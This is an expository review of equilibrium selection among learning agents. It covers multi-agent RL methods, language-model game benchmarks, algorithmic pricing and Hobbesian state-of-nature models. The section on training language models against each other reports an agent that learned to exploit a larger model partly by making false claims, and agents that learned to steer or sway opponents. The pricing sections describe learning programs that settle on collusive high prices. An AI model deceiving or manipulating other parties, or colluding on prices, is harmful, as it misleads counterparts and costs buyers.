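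For the stag hunt, suppose each of the four payoffs is equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1. In a quarter of the games, stag is better whatever the partner does, and in another quarter, hare is. In a third quarter, both all-stag and all-hare are equilibria, and by symmetry half of these runs end at all-stag. In the remaining games, each agent does best by choosing the opposite of its partner. The chance of reaching all-stag is therefore 3/8 per run, slightly below the 40% in the paper's theorem. The probability that at least one of ten runs reaches it is still about 99%, however dangerous the true game is.

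This result is modest, because anyone who can score strategies in a game with four outcomes could just compare the outcomes. The method is more useful in games with too many strategies to list, where it treats the reward as a weighted sum of a few events and randomises the weights.

In Monster-Hunt, a game based on the grid stag hunt, two agents get 5 each for catching a monster together and 2 for each apple, and an agent loses 2 for meeting the monster alone. Some useful training rewards made apples worthless and removed the penalty, or even rewarded agents for meeting the monster alone. Under these rewards, agents could learn to approach the monster without having to coordinate first. Many pairs learned to stand on one square and wait for the monster. After further training under the true rewards, the method always produced a better strategy, in which the agents meet first and then chase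 the monster together.

The method clearly outperformed ordinary policy gradient, reward sharing and several techniques that encourage exploration, though each experiment had only three repetitions. Reward sharing probably did worse because it kept both the apples and the penalty for meeting the monster alone, which lead agents to avoid the monster before they learn to catch it together.

The paper also used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Two players can trap prey more quickly together, but the larger can also eat the smaller. The researchers randomised the bonus for eating the partner and how much the players shared rewards. In the version with no penalty for losing mass, the best pair from the randomised stage earned 6.0 under the true rewards, and further training raised this to 8.9. Parallel runs of ordinary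 policy gradient earned 3.3, and a method that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states earned 3.2.

Part of this gain arose because a player gained reward by eating its partner's mass while the partner lost no reward, so the two could profit by taking turns feeding parts of themselves to each other. Their strategy combined this exchange with joint hunting. In the version that penalised lost mass, the advantage over parallel runs was much smaller, 4.3 compared with 3.8.

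The different strategies that emerge from randomised rewards can also serve as training partners. In Monster-Hunt, an agent trained with a variety of them learned to adjust to partners it had not trained with. It averaged about 21 joint catches and 3 apples per game with a partner that sought joint catches, and about 3 joint catches and 14 apples with one that ate only apples.

### Populations that grow with success

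*Malthusian Reinforcement Learning* (Leibo, Perolat and colleagues, 2019) changes how many agents learn together instead of changing the reward formula. Agents are placed on separate copies of an environment, called islands, and agents of the same "species" share one neural network. When a species earns high returns on an island, more of its members go there in the next episode, although the total number of agents stays fixed. The resulting crowding can make a previously successful strategy less rewarding.

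The Clamity game tests whether this helps agents explore. Each agent starts as a larva that can swim, and at any time it can settle permanently and grow a shell that filters food. Settling at once gives a steady reward for all 250 steps. Settling beside a patch of nutrients gives much more, but the nearest patches are more than ten steps away, outside the agent's field of view. An agent that settles near its starting point earns more the sooner it settles, so ordinary learning leads it to settle on the first step.

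Shells that touch stop filtering food, so agents that start together have a reason to spread out, and some of them reach the nutrients. Leibo and colleagues evaluated each agent alone, so the results measure what it had learned to do when no competitors were present. Agents that had trained with changing populations consistently swam to the nutrients, while agents that had trained alone never did. Adding a curiosity bonus, which rewards an agent for encountering things it failed to predict, led to occasional discoveries but no reliable improvement.

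Crowding seems to account for most of the benefit. Agents that trained in a fixed population of 32, about the size the most successful islands reached, also discovered the nutrients, but they did so less consistently and eventually went back to settling immediately. The changing population may therefore matter more for keeping a good strategy than for finding it.

This remedies premature convergence rather than a bad equilibrium among agents. A lone clam that settles at once could earn more by changing only its own behaviour, but two hare hunters would both have to change theirs to earn more.

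Crowding could still affect a stag hunt if it reduced the supply of hares. If a hare in the running game were worth 1 instead of 2, the stag threshold would fall to 1/3, and 78% of starts would reach stag. But two agents that always hunted hare would keep doing so as long as a hare was worth anything.

A second experiment is closer to a coordination problem. Agents ate two types of shrub, each of which slowed the other's growth. They earned more by repeatedly eating one type, and they benefited when other agents specialised in the other type. Populations with four species earned more per agent than populations with a single species. Each of the four species had its own network and could learn its own role, whereas agents in a single species shared a network that had to learn both roles and when to use each. The experiment did not test whether agents could leave a worse equilibrium after settling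 into it.

### Agents that avoid risk

Risk aversion has the opposite effect to concern for a partner, since it makes hunting stag less attractive. Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, examine what agents may gain in return. Their agents value an uncertain reward at less than its average. One standard formula values a random reward u at

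−(1/τ) × log(the average of exp(−τu)),

where a higher τ means more risk aversion. In the running game, a hare is still worth 2, because its payoff is certain. Stag is better only if the partner hunts it with a probability above (1 − e⁻²ᵗ)/(1 − e⁻³ᵗ), writing t for τ in the exponents. This is 67% when τ is close to zero and 91% when τ is 1. (In the experiments the parameter runs the other way, with low values for the most risk-averse agents.)

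The agents also choose with some randomness, favouring better actions but sometimes taking worse ones. With enough randomness, a game has only one equilibrium, which removes the selection problem, but that equilibrium may be a poor one. For example, suppose a risk-neutral hunter's odds of choosing stag over hare equal the exponential of stag's payoff advantage. In the only equilibrium of the running example, each agent then hunts stag about 20% of the time.

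Gonzales and colleagues tested a stag hunt in a nine-by-nine grid. Two stag hunters got 4 each, two hare hunters got 2 each, and a lone stag hunter got nothing. In the payoff table, stag becomes the better choice for a risk-neutral agent when its partner has an even chance of hunting stag, so a small change in attitude to risk can decide the outcome. The least risk-averse pairs learned to hunt stag and earned a team return of nearly 60, while the most risk-averse pairs hunted hare and earned about 20.

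The researchers then made partners unreliable by having them sometimes take a fixed action. Hare hunters kept most of their returns, whereas stag hunters' returns fell sharply. However, these losses are relative to each pair's own earlier returns. A pair that starts at 60 would have to lose two thirds of its return to fall to the 20 that the most risk-averse pairs earned with reliable partners.

Overcooked provides better evidence for risk aversion, because agents' returns with their usual partners were similar across levels of risk aversion. When the partner took a fixed action 30% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents kept 60% to 80% of their returns, while risk-neutral agents kept less than 40%. A designer who expects agents to meet unfamiliar partners may therefore prefer some risk aversion, although it can lead agents to the worse equilibrium in a stag hunt.

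### Maximising welfare with a limit on regret

Lee, Lelli and colleagues (2026), in *Phi-Actor-Critic*, train agents to maximise their total reward while limiting each agent's incentive to deviate. They measure this incentive by regret, the amount an agent could have gained by taking a different action while the others kept theirs. A penalty grows whenever an agent's estimated regret exceeds a set limit.

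The method aims for a correlated equilibrium, in which agents may coordinate through a shared signal and none can gain by consistently replacing one action with another. Limiting regret does not by itself lead to a good outcome, because in the running game neither agent has any regret when both hunt hare or when both hunt stag. The method therefore has to use total reward to choose between the two.

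Agents that maximise the total reward can still get stuck at all-hare if they start close to it, as two prosocial learners can. The training schedule reduces this risk by making the agents explore heavily at first, with no regret penalty. In the paper's stag hunt, a shared stag paid 4, a hare 3 and hunting stag alone nothing. Selfish agents do better hunting stag only if their partner does so with probability above 3/4, but for agents that maximise the total, the threshold is 3/8. Agents that start near even odds therefore move towards stag if they maximise the total and towards hare if they are selfish. This matches the results, in which Phi-Actor-Critic reached all-stag while the competing methods tended towards hare.

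The paper also reports mutual cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, which is harder to explain. Mutual defection is the only correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, and an agent can gain 2 in a single round by defecting on a cooperator, far more than the regret limit of 0.15. Cooperation could meet the limit if the agents had learned to punish defection in later rounds. Otherwise, either the total-reward objective must have outweighed the limit or the network must have underestimated regret. The reported results do not show which explanation is correct.

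In a task where agents had to spread out over several landmarks, Phi-Actor-Critic got a mean reward of −42, compared with −54 for the next best method. COMA had much lower regret but a reward of −91. In a game about harvesting apples without exhausting the supply, Phi-Actor-Critic collected a total of 134, compared with 117 for MAPPO, but divided the apples less equally.

It is unclear how much the regret limit contributed. In a chase game, removing it lowered the average reward from 12.6 to 10.9, a small change given standard deviations of more than 7. MAPPO earned 228 in the same game, but its agents' regrets were far less balanced, which Lee and colleagues interpret as one side dominating the other.

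### Who chooses the rewards, and what happens when they change back

A designer who controls only one agent may still want to make it prosocial, even if the designer cares only about that agent's own reward. Suppose two designers each choose between a selfish agent and one that maximises the sum. With uniformly distributed starts in the running game, each agent's average final reward is:

| | Partner is selfish | Partner is prosocial |
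|---|---|---|
| **Selfish agent** | 2.22 | 2.55 |
| **Prosocial agent** | 2.55 | 2.78 |

Each designer does better with a prosocial agent whatever the other chooses, so neither has to trust the other.

The same change is dangerous in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, an agent that values both rewards equally always cooperates, while a selfish one always defects. Each designer therefore does better with a selfish agent, whatever the other designer chooses, so the designers face the same dilemma as their agents. Someone with authority over both agents could avoid this by setting both rewards.

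Liu and Fang object that reward sharing assumes altruistic agents that can see each other's rewards. Their own bonus for risky actions avoids this assumption because it leaves the rewards unchanged. Reward randomisation requires someone to choose which events to reward and how to score the resulting strategies. In the original tests, every equilibrium found gave both agents the same payoff, so the scoring was uncontroversial. When equilibria favour different agents, the choice of score determines whose interests count for more. Maximising total reward has the same problem, because doubling the scale of one agent's rewards gives its interests more weight.

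Altered rewards need not be permanent if the behaviour they produce is also an equilibrium of the original game. In the running example, two agents start with stag probabilities of 0.5 and maximise the sum of their rewards. With a step size of 0.1, their probabilities rise to 0.6 and then 0.76. If the designer restores the agents' individual rewards at 0.76, both are above the selfish threshold of 2/3 and continue to all-stag. If the designer restores them one update earlier, at 0.6, both return to hare. A brief change can therefore be enough, as it was for the employees who kept up their effort after a temporary bonus ended, but here it has to last until the agents pass the threshold.

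The last stage of reward randomisation tests this directly by training agents under the true rewards. In the Agar.io version that penalised lost mass, cooperation fell only slightly during this stage, from 2.2 to 2.0 joint catches per game, while rewards rose. In the other version, cooperation and rewards both rose. But a limited period of further training cannot show that the behaviour will last indefinitely. If agents keep making random mistakes at equal rates, all-hare is still the stochastically stable outcome of the running game, although agents may take a very long time to return to it.

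In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, no choice of timing works, because agents that keep learning under the original rewards go back to mutual defection.

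## Language-model agents and pricing software

Most of the learners described so far started with random policies and learned only from their rewards. A language model, by contrast, is a neural network already trained to continue text. That text probably includes many discussions of the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma, and the developer has usually trained the model further to be helpful. The model may therefore choose stag on its first move, before it has learned anything from play.

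In most studies of language-model agents, researchers describe a game in words, add the results of any earlier rounds, and ask the model for a choice. The model can react to those results, but its parameters stay fixed. These studies therefore measure how the model tends to play, but cannot show how further learning would change its behavior.

### Stag hunts described in words

Lorè and Heydari asked three early models to play the same games within different stories. Each model made 300 choices for each combination of game and story. *Same Game, Different Story* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) compares two of the stories, a business meeting and a conversation between friends, using values read from Lorè and Heydari's charts. The table shows how often each model cooperated, which in the stag hunt means hunting stag.

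| Model | Stag hunt, business | Stag hunt, friends | Prisoner's dilemma, business | Prisoner's dilemma, friends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 17% | 34% | 9% | 32% |
| Llama 2 | 57% | 100% | 3% | 91% |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 100% | 0% | 99% |

In the business story, GPT-4 behaved roughly in line with payoff dominance. It usually cooperated in the stag hunt and never did in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium. In the story about friends, it almost always cooperated in both games. The payoffs were the same in both stories, so no criterion based on payoffs alone can explain the change.

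In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested 15 newer models on 1,535 stories about risks from AI, including 317 stag hunts. The table shows the share of choices that served the highest total payoff for seven of the models and the average for all 15.

| Model | Stag hunt | Prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 85% | 18% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 70% | 98% |
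| GPT-5.1 | 55% | 44% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 26% | 8% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% | 2% |
| Average of 15 models | 57% | 47% |

Gemini 3 Flash's choices fit payoff dominance, while DeepSeek V3.2's and Grok 4.1 Fast's look more cautious. The choices of Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.2 are harder to explain, because both models cooperated more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt. The two games used stories about different subjects, which may account for this. More capable models did not reliably do better. Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, chose stag 79% of the time, compared with 31% for Gemini 3 Pro.

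These results provide little evidence about risk dominance. The sample story in Cobben and colleagues' paper ranks the outcomes in words, without numbers. If the stag hunt stories are also written this way, a model can tell which equilibrium is payoff-dominant, but not how likely its partner must be to hunt stag before stag becomes the better choice. A clearer test would keep the wording fixed and vary the payoffs, as Dal Bó and colleagues did with people. *Be Careful Who You Trust* (2026) cautions more generally that theories of equilibrium selection are useful reference points but do not establish that language models form and revise beliefs as those theories assume.

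Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 games, including two stag hunts, and reports coordination rates between 62% and 85%. These rates pool the stag hunts with other games such as battle of the sexes. Even a separate rate for the stag hunts would be a poor measure of how often models choose stag, since two players who both choose hare also coordinate.

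Some prompts strongly hint that a model should cooperate. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk* (2026), four players each get 10 if all of them hunt stag, a hare is worth 3, and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing. If the others choose independently, stag is the better choice when each of them hunts it more than 67% of the time. But the prompt includes the name "stag hunt", so a model could repeat advice it has read about the game. *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026) uses a riskier version with ten players, where a successful stag hunt is worth 20 and a hare 12. Under the same assumption of independent choices, stag is the better choice only if each of the other nine hunts it more than 94% of the time. The prompt includes the fact that everyone earns far more when the group coordinates on stag, which gives a model a reason to expect the others to try.

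Small changes in wording can affect a model's choices even when the story stays the same. *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026) gave models a pre-filled choice in two group games. The same model could give that choice a high probability under one wording and almost none after a trivial rephrasing. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) provides some evidence on the other side. It redescribed a game about contributing to a common fund as a community project, and Llama 3.3 70B contributed 94% of its tokens under both descriptions. The paper concludes that strategic calculation matters more than phrasing, but this fits its other model, o1-mini, less well, because the share of free riders fell from 69% to 46% under the new description.

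### Taking turns and repeated dilemmas

In battle of the sexes, two players want to choose the same activity but prefer different ones. *Playing repeated games with large language models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2025) uses payoffs of 10 for the player whose favourite they both choose, 7 for the other, and 0 for each if they choose differently. Neither pure equilibrium is payoff-dominant, and risk dominance does not separate them either, because the product of the players' losses from deviating is 70 at both. People who play the game repeatedly often coordinate by taking turns.

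Akata and colleagues had GPT-4 play ten rounds of a game in which two players score only if they choose the same activity, but each scores more for a different one. Its partner was a program that alternated between the two activities. GPT-4 chose its own higher-scoring activity every time, so they matched in only half the rounds, and it earned 50 points, compared with 85 if it had alternated too. It still did not alternate when the researchers changed the labels, the order of the options, the story and the payoffs. When asked to predict the program's next move, GPT-4 did so correctly from round 5 onwards, but it began to alternate only when it had to make the prediction before choosing. In an experiment with 195 people, predicting first also helped GPT-4 coordinate with human partners.

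Other models vary widely in the same game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet coordinated almost perfectly by the end of the repeated game, whereas Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated. Exchanging messages does not reliably improve coordination. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that messages improved coordination in the prisoner's dilemma, but that in battle of the sexes GPT-4o improved markedly over the rounds when no messages were exchanged. Results also varied between Arabic, English and Vietnamese prompts, though the researchers ran fewer trials of this game and some of that variation may be chance.

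In the repeated prisoner's dilemma used by Akata and colleagues, each player got 8 points for mutual cooperation and 5 for mutual defection, while a player who defected on a cooperator got 10 and the cooperator got nothing. Two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in all ten rounds. But when its opponent was a program that defected once and then always cooperated, GPT-4 defected for the rest of the game. This earned it 90 points instead of the 72 it would have earned by going back to cooperation, but the same behavior would have lowered its score against a partner that copied its last move. GPT-4 did start cooperating again when the prompt mentioned that other players sometimes make mistakes.

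Affonso found that cooperation in prisoner's dilemmas and similar games varied widely among newer models, from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The two figures aren't directly comparable because Opus 4.6 played only against programmed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano also played against other models, some of which rarely cooperated. The models' responses to a partner's last move are more informative. Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its partner had cooperated and 5% after a defection, compared with about 2% and 1% for GPT-5 Nano. Two copies of Opus 4.6 would probably keep cooperating once they had started. GPT-5 Nano gives a partner no reason to cooperate, because it almost always defects whatever the partner does.

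Even so, cooperating in these games does not select a better equilibrium, because the prompts gave the number of rounds and defecting throughout is then the only equilibrium outcome. A self-interested player would defect in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. Gemini 3 Pro's play partly fit this pattern, since it cooperated more than half the time through round 9 and never in round 10, while Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round. A selection problem arises when the players do not know which round will be the last, as in the Trigger example. Akata and colleagues varied the chance of another round and found that GPT-4 did not adjust to it.

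*GT-HarmBench* found that models cooperated in nearly half of its one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, but *CoopEval* (2026) found that current models nearly always defected in its four social dilemmas when there was no mechanism to support cooperation, such as repetition. Cobben and colleagues classify *CoopEval* as a benchmark without realistic safety scenarios, so this difference may also be an effect of the story used to present the payoffs.

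### Conventions and selection in groups of models

Groups of language models can also settle on one equilibrium when the payoffs don't favor any. In the naming game, agents meet in pairs and try to pick the same name for something. Any name will do as long as everyone uses it, so there are many equally good equilibria. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli had populations of language models play this game in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2024). Each agent remembered its own past encounters and used them to guess what its next partner would say. The populations formed shared conventions without central direction, and a committed minority that kept using another name could overturn them. Earlier laboratory experiments with people suggested that such a minority needs to be about 25% of the group, although estimates from real-world changes range from 0.3% to 40%.

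Leaving a bad equilibrium is harder than replacing one name with another. Suppose each member of a large population responds to the actual share of stag hunters in the running example. If everyone starts out hunting stag, a committed group of hare hunters can tip the rest once it exceeds one third of the population. If everyone starts out hunting hare, the committed stag hunters must exceed two thirds, so a minority cannot tip the rest. Agents that remember only a few encounters might tip earlier by chance, in either direction.

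The mix of models in a population can also change because users drop models that do badly. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) studied this in a collective-risk dilemma, where players contribute to a shared target and may all lose if the group misses it. Within a single group, the model that contributes least always does better than the others. Selection therefore favoured Qwen3-235B, and groups reached the target less often than they would have with randomly chosen models. In larger populations facing moderate or high risk, selection favoured Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose copies achieved the best total outcome when they played together. Population size probably matters because groups that reach the target can outscore groups that fail. Weak selection or the removal of one candidate model could change which model was favoured.

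### Training language models against each other

In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) tested whether cooperative habits survive reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with a policy gradient method in which each agent maximised its own reward. The agents played three games. The first was the repeated prisoner's dilemma, with its actions labelled A and B and its name left out, which made it harder for a model to rely on what it had read. In the second, the agents divided items that they valued differently. In the third, Trust-and-Split, each agent had private information about how much it valued some coins, and the two exchanged messages before proposing how to divide them.

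This naive training led to greedy play in every game and every model family. In the prisoner's dilemma, all the models began with more reward than mutual defection gives, but lost that advantage during training. As with small networks, cooperating at the start does not help unless the cooperation depends on what the partner does. In Trust-and-Split, the agents told the truth about their private information and then proposed to take all the coins.

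Advantage Alignment, the opponent-shaping method described earlier, changed the outcome in most runs. Piche and colleagues combined it with training against earlier versions of the agent and a less noisy way of estimating advantages. Over three runs per setting, agents averaged 2.96 per round in the prisoner's dilemma with the full method and 1.0 without the Advantage Alignment term. In Trust-and-Split, they averaged 41 with the term and 29 without it.

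Training agents to maximise the sum of their rewards worked even better in Trust-and-Split, as long as both agents had learned that way. They averaged 49.9 with each other, but only 17.5 against a greedy agent, which got 50.6. An agent trained with Advantage Alignment did much better against a greedy agent, getting 26.2 to the greedy agent's 30.0. Piche and colleagues then trained new agents against frozen ones. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model that they had not trained on the game, partly by making false claims about which player valued the coins more. An agent trained against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent learned to cooperate, since acting greedily did not earn it more reward.

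The method is still unreliable. Two of eight runs ended in greedy play, and with so few runs the true failure rate could be from about 3% to 65%. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B, all three runs broke down after roughly 400 training steps and produced malformed text. Training also requires the other agent's advantages, which competing companies are unlikely to share, although the finished agent can act without them. The tests covered only two-player games and did not include a stag hunt.

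Related work on trained agents that influence others addresses a different question. Piche and colleagues cite ShapeLLM, whose agents learned to steer opponents into equilibria where the agents could exploit them. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained agents to play Avalon, a game of hidden roles, against models without such training. The agents became good at inferring roles, and learned to sway votes when the reward included that effect. Because the opponents did not learn, the Avalon experiments cannot show which equilibrium two learning agents would reach.

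### How pricing programs settle on high prices

A program that learns to set prices from experience can face a repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs used earlier, two sellers earn 3 each when both charge a high price and 2 each when both charge a low one, and a seller that undercuts a high-priced rival earns 4. High prices can be an equilibrium if the programs can react to each other's past prices, because each can respond to a price cut with low prices, much as Trigger responds to a defection.

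*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello, 2020) reports that Q-learning programs in simulated markets consistently learned to charge more than the equilibrium price of a single round, without communicating. When one program cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and both then gradually returned to high prices.

High prices can also persist without punishment. Suppose two programs have no memory of past prices and keep only an estimate of what each price earns. Both learned that a low price earns 2 when the rival's price was also low, and later that a high price earns 3 when the rival's was also high. If they now stop exploring, they keep charging the high price and never try undercutting, which would earn 4. A few experiments would not change this. With a learning step of 0.1, one price cut raises the estimate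 for the low price from 2 to 2.2, and it takes seven cuts to raise it above 3. This is premature convergence, since either seller could gain by changing only its own price.

*Learning to Charge More* (2025) analyses Q-learning sellers that eventually stop experimenting and then repeat the same prices permanently. It gives conditions under which high prices persist and a lower bound on the probability that they arise. The paper distinguishes this "naive collusion" from strategies such as Trigger, which punish any price cut permanently. Those strategies are an equilibrium for patient sellers, while naive collusion is one only if its price is an equilibrium of a single round. The paper also cites Abada and Lambin (2023), who attribute apparently collusive prices to imperfect exploration.

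The review *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) describes simulations in which Q-learning sellers did not collude if they explored enough. This supports the idea that poor exploration causes some high prices, but poor exploration does not easily explain the temporary punishments that Calvano and colleagues observed. Poor exploration and punishment are probably both real causes, and which one operates depends on what the programs can remember and how long they explore.

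Buyers pay the same high price whatever caused it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) cites the argument that high prices are harmful whatever rule or learning process produced them, but also warns regulators against treating every high algorithmic price as collusion. The cause does affect how stable the prices are. If they result from poor exploration, a seller with a better program can profit by undercutting its rival. If instead the rival's program would punish a price cut, undercutting may be unprofitable.

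In *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023, revised August 2026), Conjeaud studies how much exploration sellers would choose for their pricing programs. Two sellers each set the exploration level of a Q-learning program and then collect its long-run average profit. In every equilibrium between the sellers, both earn more than at the strict equilibrium of the one-shot game. High prices can therefore result from equilibrium choices by the sellers, even if the programs keep prices high only because they failed to explore. In simulations, the sellers tended to choose more exploration than would have maximised their joint profit, so competition reduced their gain but did not eliminate it.

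### Petrol stations in Germany

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence from a real market, German petrol stations. The researchers did not know which stations had adopted pricing software, so they looked for abrupt changes in pricing patterns that the software would be likely to cause. Most of these changes occurred around 2017, when the software became widely available.

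A station might adopt pricing software when its local market is already changing, so a simple comparison between adopters and other stations could mislead. The researchers therefore used brand headquarters' decisions to predict adoption. These decisions affect many stations and are less likely to reflect conditions around any one of them.

In a working-paper version, Assad and colleagues estimated that adopting pricing software raised margins by 9%, but only for stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software and rose by 28% when both did. Margins are the gap between the pump price and the station's costs, so pump prices rose by a much smaller percentage.

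This pattern suggests that the software weakened competition. If it had raised margins only by predicting demand better, margins should also have risen for stations without competitors and for a single adopter facing one rival. The researchers did not observe the programs, so they could not determine how this happened. Two stations' programs might have learned to punish price cuts or stopped exploring too early, or the stations might have used software from the same supplier with similar rules built in. The simulations do not identify the cause either, because, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* notes, there is little evidence that companies commonly use Q-learning to set prices.

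## The state of nature as a bad equilibrium

Political philosophers studied bad equilibria long before multi-agent reinforcement learning existed. They usually start from the state of nature, in which people live without government. Everyone would do better under a social contract, an agreement or set of norms that keeps the peace, but each person may have good reason not to act as though one existed unless others do too. Philosophers disagree about what keeps people in the state of nature, and each explanation suggests a different way out.

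### Hobbes and the prisoner's dilemma

In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes argues that people without a government end up in a war of everyone against everyone. They are roughly equal in strength, so anyone can hope to take what a neighbour has. They distrust one another, which Hobbes calls diffidence, and they fight over reputation. Since nobody can be sure that a neighbour won't attack, the safest policy is to attack first. Farming and trade stop because nobody can count on keeping what they produce.

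*Unravelling into war* (Schaefer and Sohn, 2021) reviews attempts to model this argument as a game. John Rawls called Hobbes's state of nature the classical example of a prisoner's dilemma, and David Gauthier compared it to international disarmament. With the payoffs used earlier, attacking yields 1 more than keeping the peace, whatever the neighbour does. A sovereign who fined every attacker more than 1 would make peace the better choice in every case. Hobbes asks for such a punishment, one "greater than the benefit they expect by the breach of their Covenant".

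However, the prisoner's dilemma leaves out much of what Hobbes describes. He writes that some people "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds" and attack only because others might. In a prisoner's dilemma, a player attacks even a neighbour who is certain to keep the peace, so fear has no role. Skyrms, in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, finds this reading too pessimistic even for a follower of Hobbes. Rational players of the one-shot game would refuse to join a contract and would break any existing one, whereas Hobbes wanted to show that rational people would support one.

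Gregory Kavka instead used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which reputation can matter. Schaefer and Sohn object that this game is no better than the one-shot version if the players know which round is last. If they don't know, both war and peace can be equilibria, so the model cannot show that war is inevitable.

### Hobbes and the assurance game

*Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* (Moehler, 2009) argues that people in the state of nature are playing a stag hunt, which philosophers often call an assurance game. They prefer peace to conquest but attack because they lack assurance that others will keep the peace.

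Moehler's evidence is that Hobbes separates two of his laws of nature, the rules Hobbes thinks reason recommends. One tells people to give up their right to everything if others will do the same, and the other tells them to keep the agreements they have made. Moehler concludes that leaving the state of nature requires only assurance, and that the problem of people breaking their word arises after society exists.

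The sovereign is still necessary in Moehler's account. Once society exists, the sovereign must always punish the Foole, Hobbes's name for someone who thinks it reasonable to break an agreement whenever that pays. The punishment can extend to exclusion or death. Moehler compares this policy to a grim strategy, another name for the Trigger strategy described earlier. But if everyone had the preferences of a stag hunter, nobody would want to defect from a working society, and the sovereign would have no one to punish. The punishment matters only if some people have, or might have, other preferences.

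Schaefer and Sohn make that their main objection. Hobbes says that some people enjoy conquest and pursue it further than their safety requires, and an assurance game leaves them out. They also point out that people in the state of nature can talk, signal their intentions and act one after another. Acting in turn would be enough in the stag hunt example, because if one hunter visibly set off after the stag, the partner would get 3 by following and only 2 by hunting hare, so the first hunter could safely go. Finally, peace is an equilibrium of the assurance game, so war does not necessarily follow from it.

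How serious this last objection is depends on what the model is for. Hobbes claimed to deduce war from definitions, as in geometry, so a faithful reconstruction of his argument should have war as its only equilibrium. Skyrms (2004), in *The Stag Hunt and the Evolution of Social Structure*, instead aims to model the social contract, and argues that any useful model of it must have at least two equilibria. If the state of nature were not an equilibrium, people would have no trouble leaving it, and if the contract were not an equilibrium, it would not last. On Hobbes's account, people can have peace only by changing the game, whereas on Skyrms's, peace is already an equilibrium of the game they are playing and they have to find a way to reach it.

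### A few people who prefer conquest

*Why We Can't All Just Get Along* (2002) combines the two games by dividing people into moderates, who have the preferences of a stag hunter, and dominators, who have those of a prisoner's dilemma player. It calls a meeting between the two types an assurance dilemma. The dominator attacks whatever the other person does, so a moderate who recognises one should attack too.

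The choice is harder when a moderate can't tell whether the neighbour is a moderate or a dominator. Suppose moderates have the payoffs of the running stag hunt example, so that a moderate should keep the peace only if the neighbour will do so with probability above 2/3. If 10% of people are dominators, a moderate should keep the peace only if they expect at least 74% of the other moderates to do so. If 30% are dominators, that threshold rises to 95%, and if more than a third are, moderates should attack even if they trust one another completely.

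Fewer dominators are enough to make moderates attack when being attacked is very harmful. If a peaceful person who is attacked loses 97 instead of getting 0, the threshold rises from 67% to 99%, and moderates should attack once dominators make up 1% of the population. Hun Chung's model, which Schaefer and Sohn discuss, relies on this effect. In it, war is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators or if people value their lives highly enough. Schaefer and Sohn object that the model could do without dominators only if people valued their lives infinitely, in which case they would not take even a slight risk to help someone.

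In their own model, trust breaks down without dominators. People care about how much they have compared with others, and each is unsure how much the others care. This uncertainty gives some people a reason to attack, which gives others a reason to fear them, until war is the only equilibrium. The argument resembles the earlier one in which slight uncertainty about the value of a hare led both hunters to choose hare.

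*War or peace?* (Vanderschraaf, 2006) drops the assumption that people can reason this far about each other. In its model, individuals have different preferences, meet repeatedly, and change their behaviour as they learn from the results. They can converge to peace or to war depending on the starting conditions, but even a small percentage of dominators tends to bring about war. Moderates who are attacked start attacking first, which puts other moderates in more danger.

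A simpler case than his shows how one person could do this. Suppose a village of 100 people has one dominator, who always attacks, and 99 moderates. The most nervous moderate starts attacking once one other person does, the next most nervous once two others do, and so on. The dominator then sets off the whole village. But if every moderate waited until at least two others were attacking, the dominator would have no effect. The outcome in this village depends on how nervousness is distributed among the moderates, and especially on whether any of them reacts to a single attacker.

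Schaefer and Sohn criticise Vanderschraaf's model because it relies on simulations, which do not prove its results, and because it produces war only when dominators are present. Both points count against it as a reconstruction of Hobbes, but they matter much less for artificial agents, which usually learn from repeated encounters without knowing one another's preferences.

### Hume's meadow and the growth of convention

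Rousseau's deer hunt, the origin of the stag hunt game, shows that cooperation can fail even when nobody wants to exploit anybody. David Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* argues that cooperation is harder in large groups. Two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the other's mind and sees that the project will fail if either drops out, but Hume thought it practically impossible for a thousand people to agree on such a project.

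Skyrms interprets the meadow as a stag hunt in which trust becomes harder as the group grows. In the running game, the threshold was 97% when the hunt needed all 16 hunters, and it rises to about 99.96% when the hunt needs all of a thousand.

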